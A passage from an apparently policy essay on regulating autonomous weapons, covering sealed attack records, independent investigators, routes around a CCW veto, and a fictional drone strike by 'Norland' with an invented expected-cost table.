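An officer could still falsify the record when first writing it, but would have to do so before knowing which attacks would attract attention. A false account written in a hurry may also contradict the wreckage or the witnesses.

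### An independent investigator

Anyone investigating an autonomous strike would usually need the attacker's own files. Governments at war will hesitate to hand these over, because the files could reveal a weapon's vulnerabilities to an enemy.

A treaty could let investigators treat a missing or altered record of an attack as a breach in itself. The government would then have to show that a person had made the decision, so investigators would no longer have to prove what the software did. To protect secrets, a few approved inspectors could examine the files for a single attack without taking copies.

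The investigations in Syria suggest two further rules. A majority of members should be able to open or extend an investigation, so that no single government can end it, as Russia did in 2017. Investigators should also have a deadline, because the finding on Douma came years too late. A quick report with names, photographs and a clear sequence of events would give campaigners some of the evidence that Rosert and Sauer found missing.

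None of this would work against a state outside the treaty, because it would have no obligation to cooperate with investigators. They would have to rely on wreckage, witnesses and luck, as in Zaporizhzhia.

### A treaty that no single state can block

Under the CCW's current mandate, any party can still block a binding agreement in 2028. Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* notes that the campaigns against mines and cluster munitions each left the CCW after one failed conference, while the campaign against autonomous weapons stayed for years.

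Governments could also use the CCW's own rules to get around a veto. Stop Killer Robots says that under Article 8 of the Convention, any party can propose a new protocol in writing. If a majority of parties agree, currently at least 65, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. The 66 parties that were ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft would be one more than needed, but some may not be willing to proceed over American and Russian opposition. States at the conference might also disagree about whether to decide by vote, though Rosert and Sauer say that consensus is a CCW tradition and not necessarily a legal requirement.

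The mine treaty seems to have restrained the United States, which never joined, for two decades, although its influence has since faded. Scharre therefore goes too far in calling a ban "meaningless" if it leaves out the major military powers. Autonomous weapons would be a harder case, because Russia and Ukraine are developing them during a war and neither is likely to join a ban soon.

In 2020, Rosert and Sauer thought it was too early to leave the CCW. Only 30 of its parties supported a ban, no government was leading the effort as Canada had on mines, and supporters in the global South had not formed a coalition with Western states. That has partly changed. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as leading the push for a binding protocol. None of them is a leading military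 power, but neither were the governments that led the campaigns against mines and cluster munitions.

### The same attack with and without records

Suppose Norland, the fictional state that once fired banned shells, sends twelve drones to a river crossing where enemy soldiers are retreating. Its officers program the drones to attack anyone they detect in a four-square-kilometre area. The drones kill nine soldiers and three ferry workers.

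In the first version, nobody has to keep records. Norland admits the drones were its own but says an operator approved every target. The wreckage contains software for recognising people, but also working antennas, so the claim could be true. Two years later, a panel of experts reports that autonomous targeting was "possible". Norland's allies say the facts are unclear, and a neighbour orders the same drones.

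In the second version, Norland belongs to a treaty that bans autonomous attacks on people and requires sealed records. Investigators request the files and receive them ten days later, and the fingerprints match. The files show that a major approved the area and the launch, but nobody approved the targets. If Norland had refused to provide them, the investigators would have found a breach anyway. They publish their report within six weeks, with the ferry workers' names. Two governments stop selling Norland drone parts, and the neighbour writes the ban into its training manual.

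Norland might have weighed the attack beforehand using the decision rule introduced earlier, holding back if the total expected cost was higher than the military gain, here 10. Multiplying the chances in the first two rows gives p. All the numbers are invented.

| | No records | Records and an investigator | Records and an investigator, but weak condemnation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of proving who launched the drones | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
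| Chance of proving that no person chose the targets | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Both together (p) | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Cost of condemnation (C) | 16 | 16 | 5 |
| Expected cost of condemnation (p × C) | 2.9 | 10.1 | 3.2 |
| Expected cost of retaliation (q × R) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total expected cost | 6.9 | 14.1 | 7.2 |
| Norland's choice | Attack | Hold back | Attack |

To stop Norland, C would have to exceed 33 without records, but only about 9.5 with records and an investigator. But the last column is probably closest to present conditions, since no government appears to have condemned an attack for being autonomous.

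Scharre and Lamberth think fear of reprisal, not international condemnation, restrains armies in the middle of a war. In this example, Norland's expected loss from retaliation drops to zero if the enemy already uses such drones. Its total expected loss would then be 10.1, against a gain of 10, even with records, an investigator and strong condemnation. Records and investigators would therefore do most to restrain states whose enemies have not yet used these weapons.
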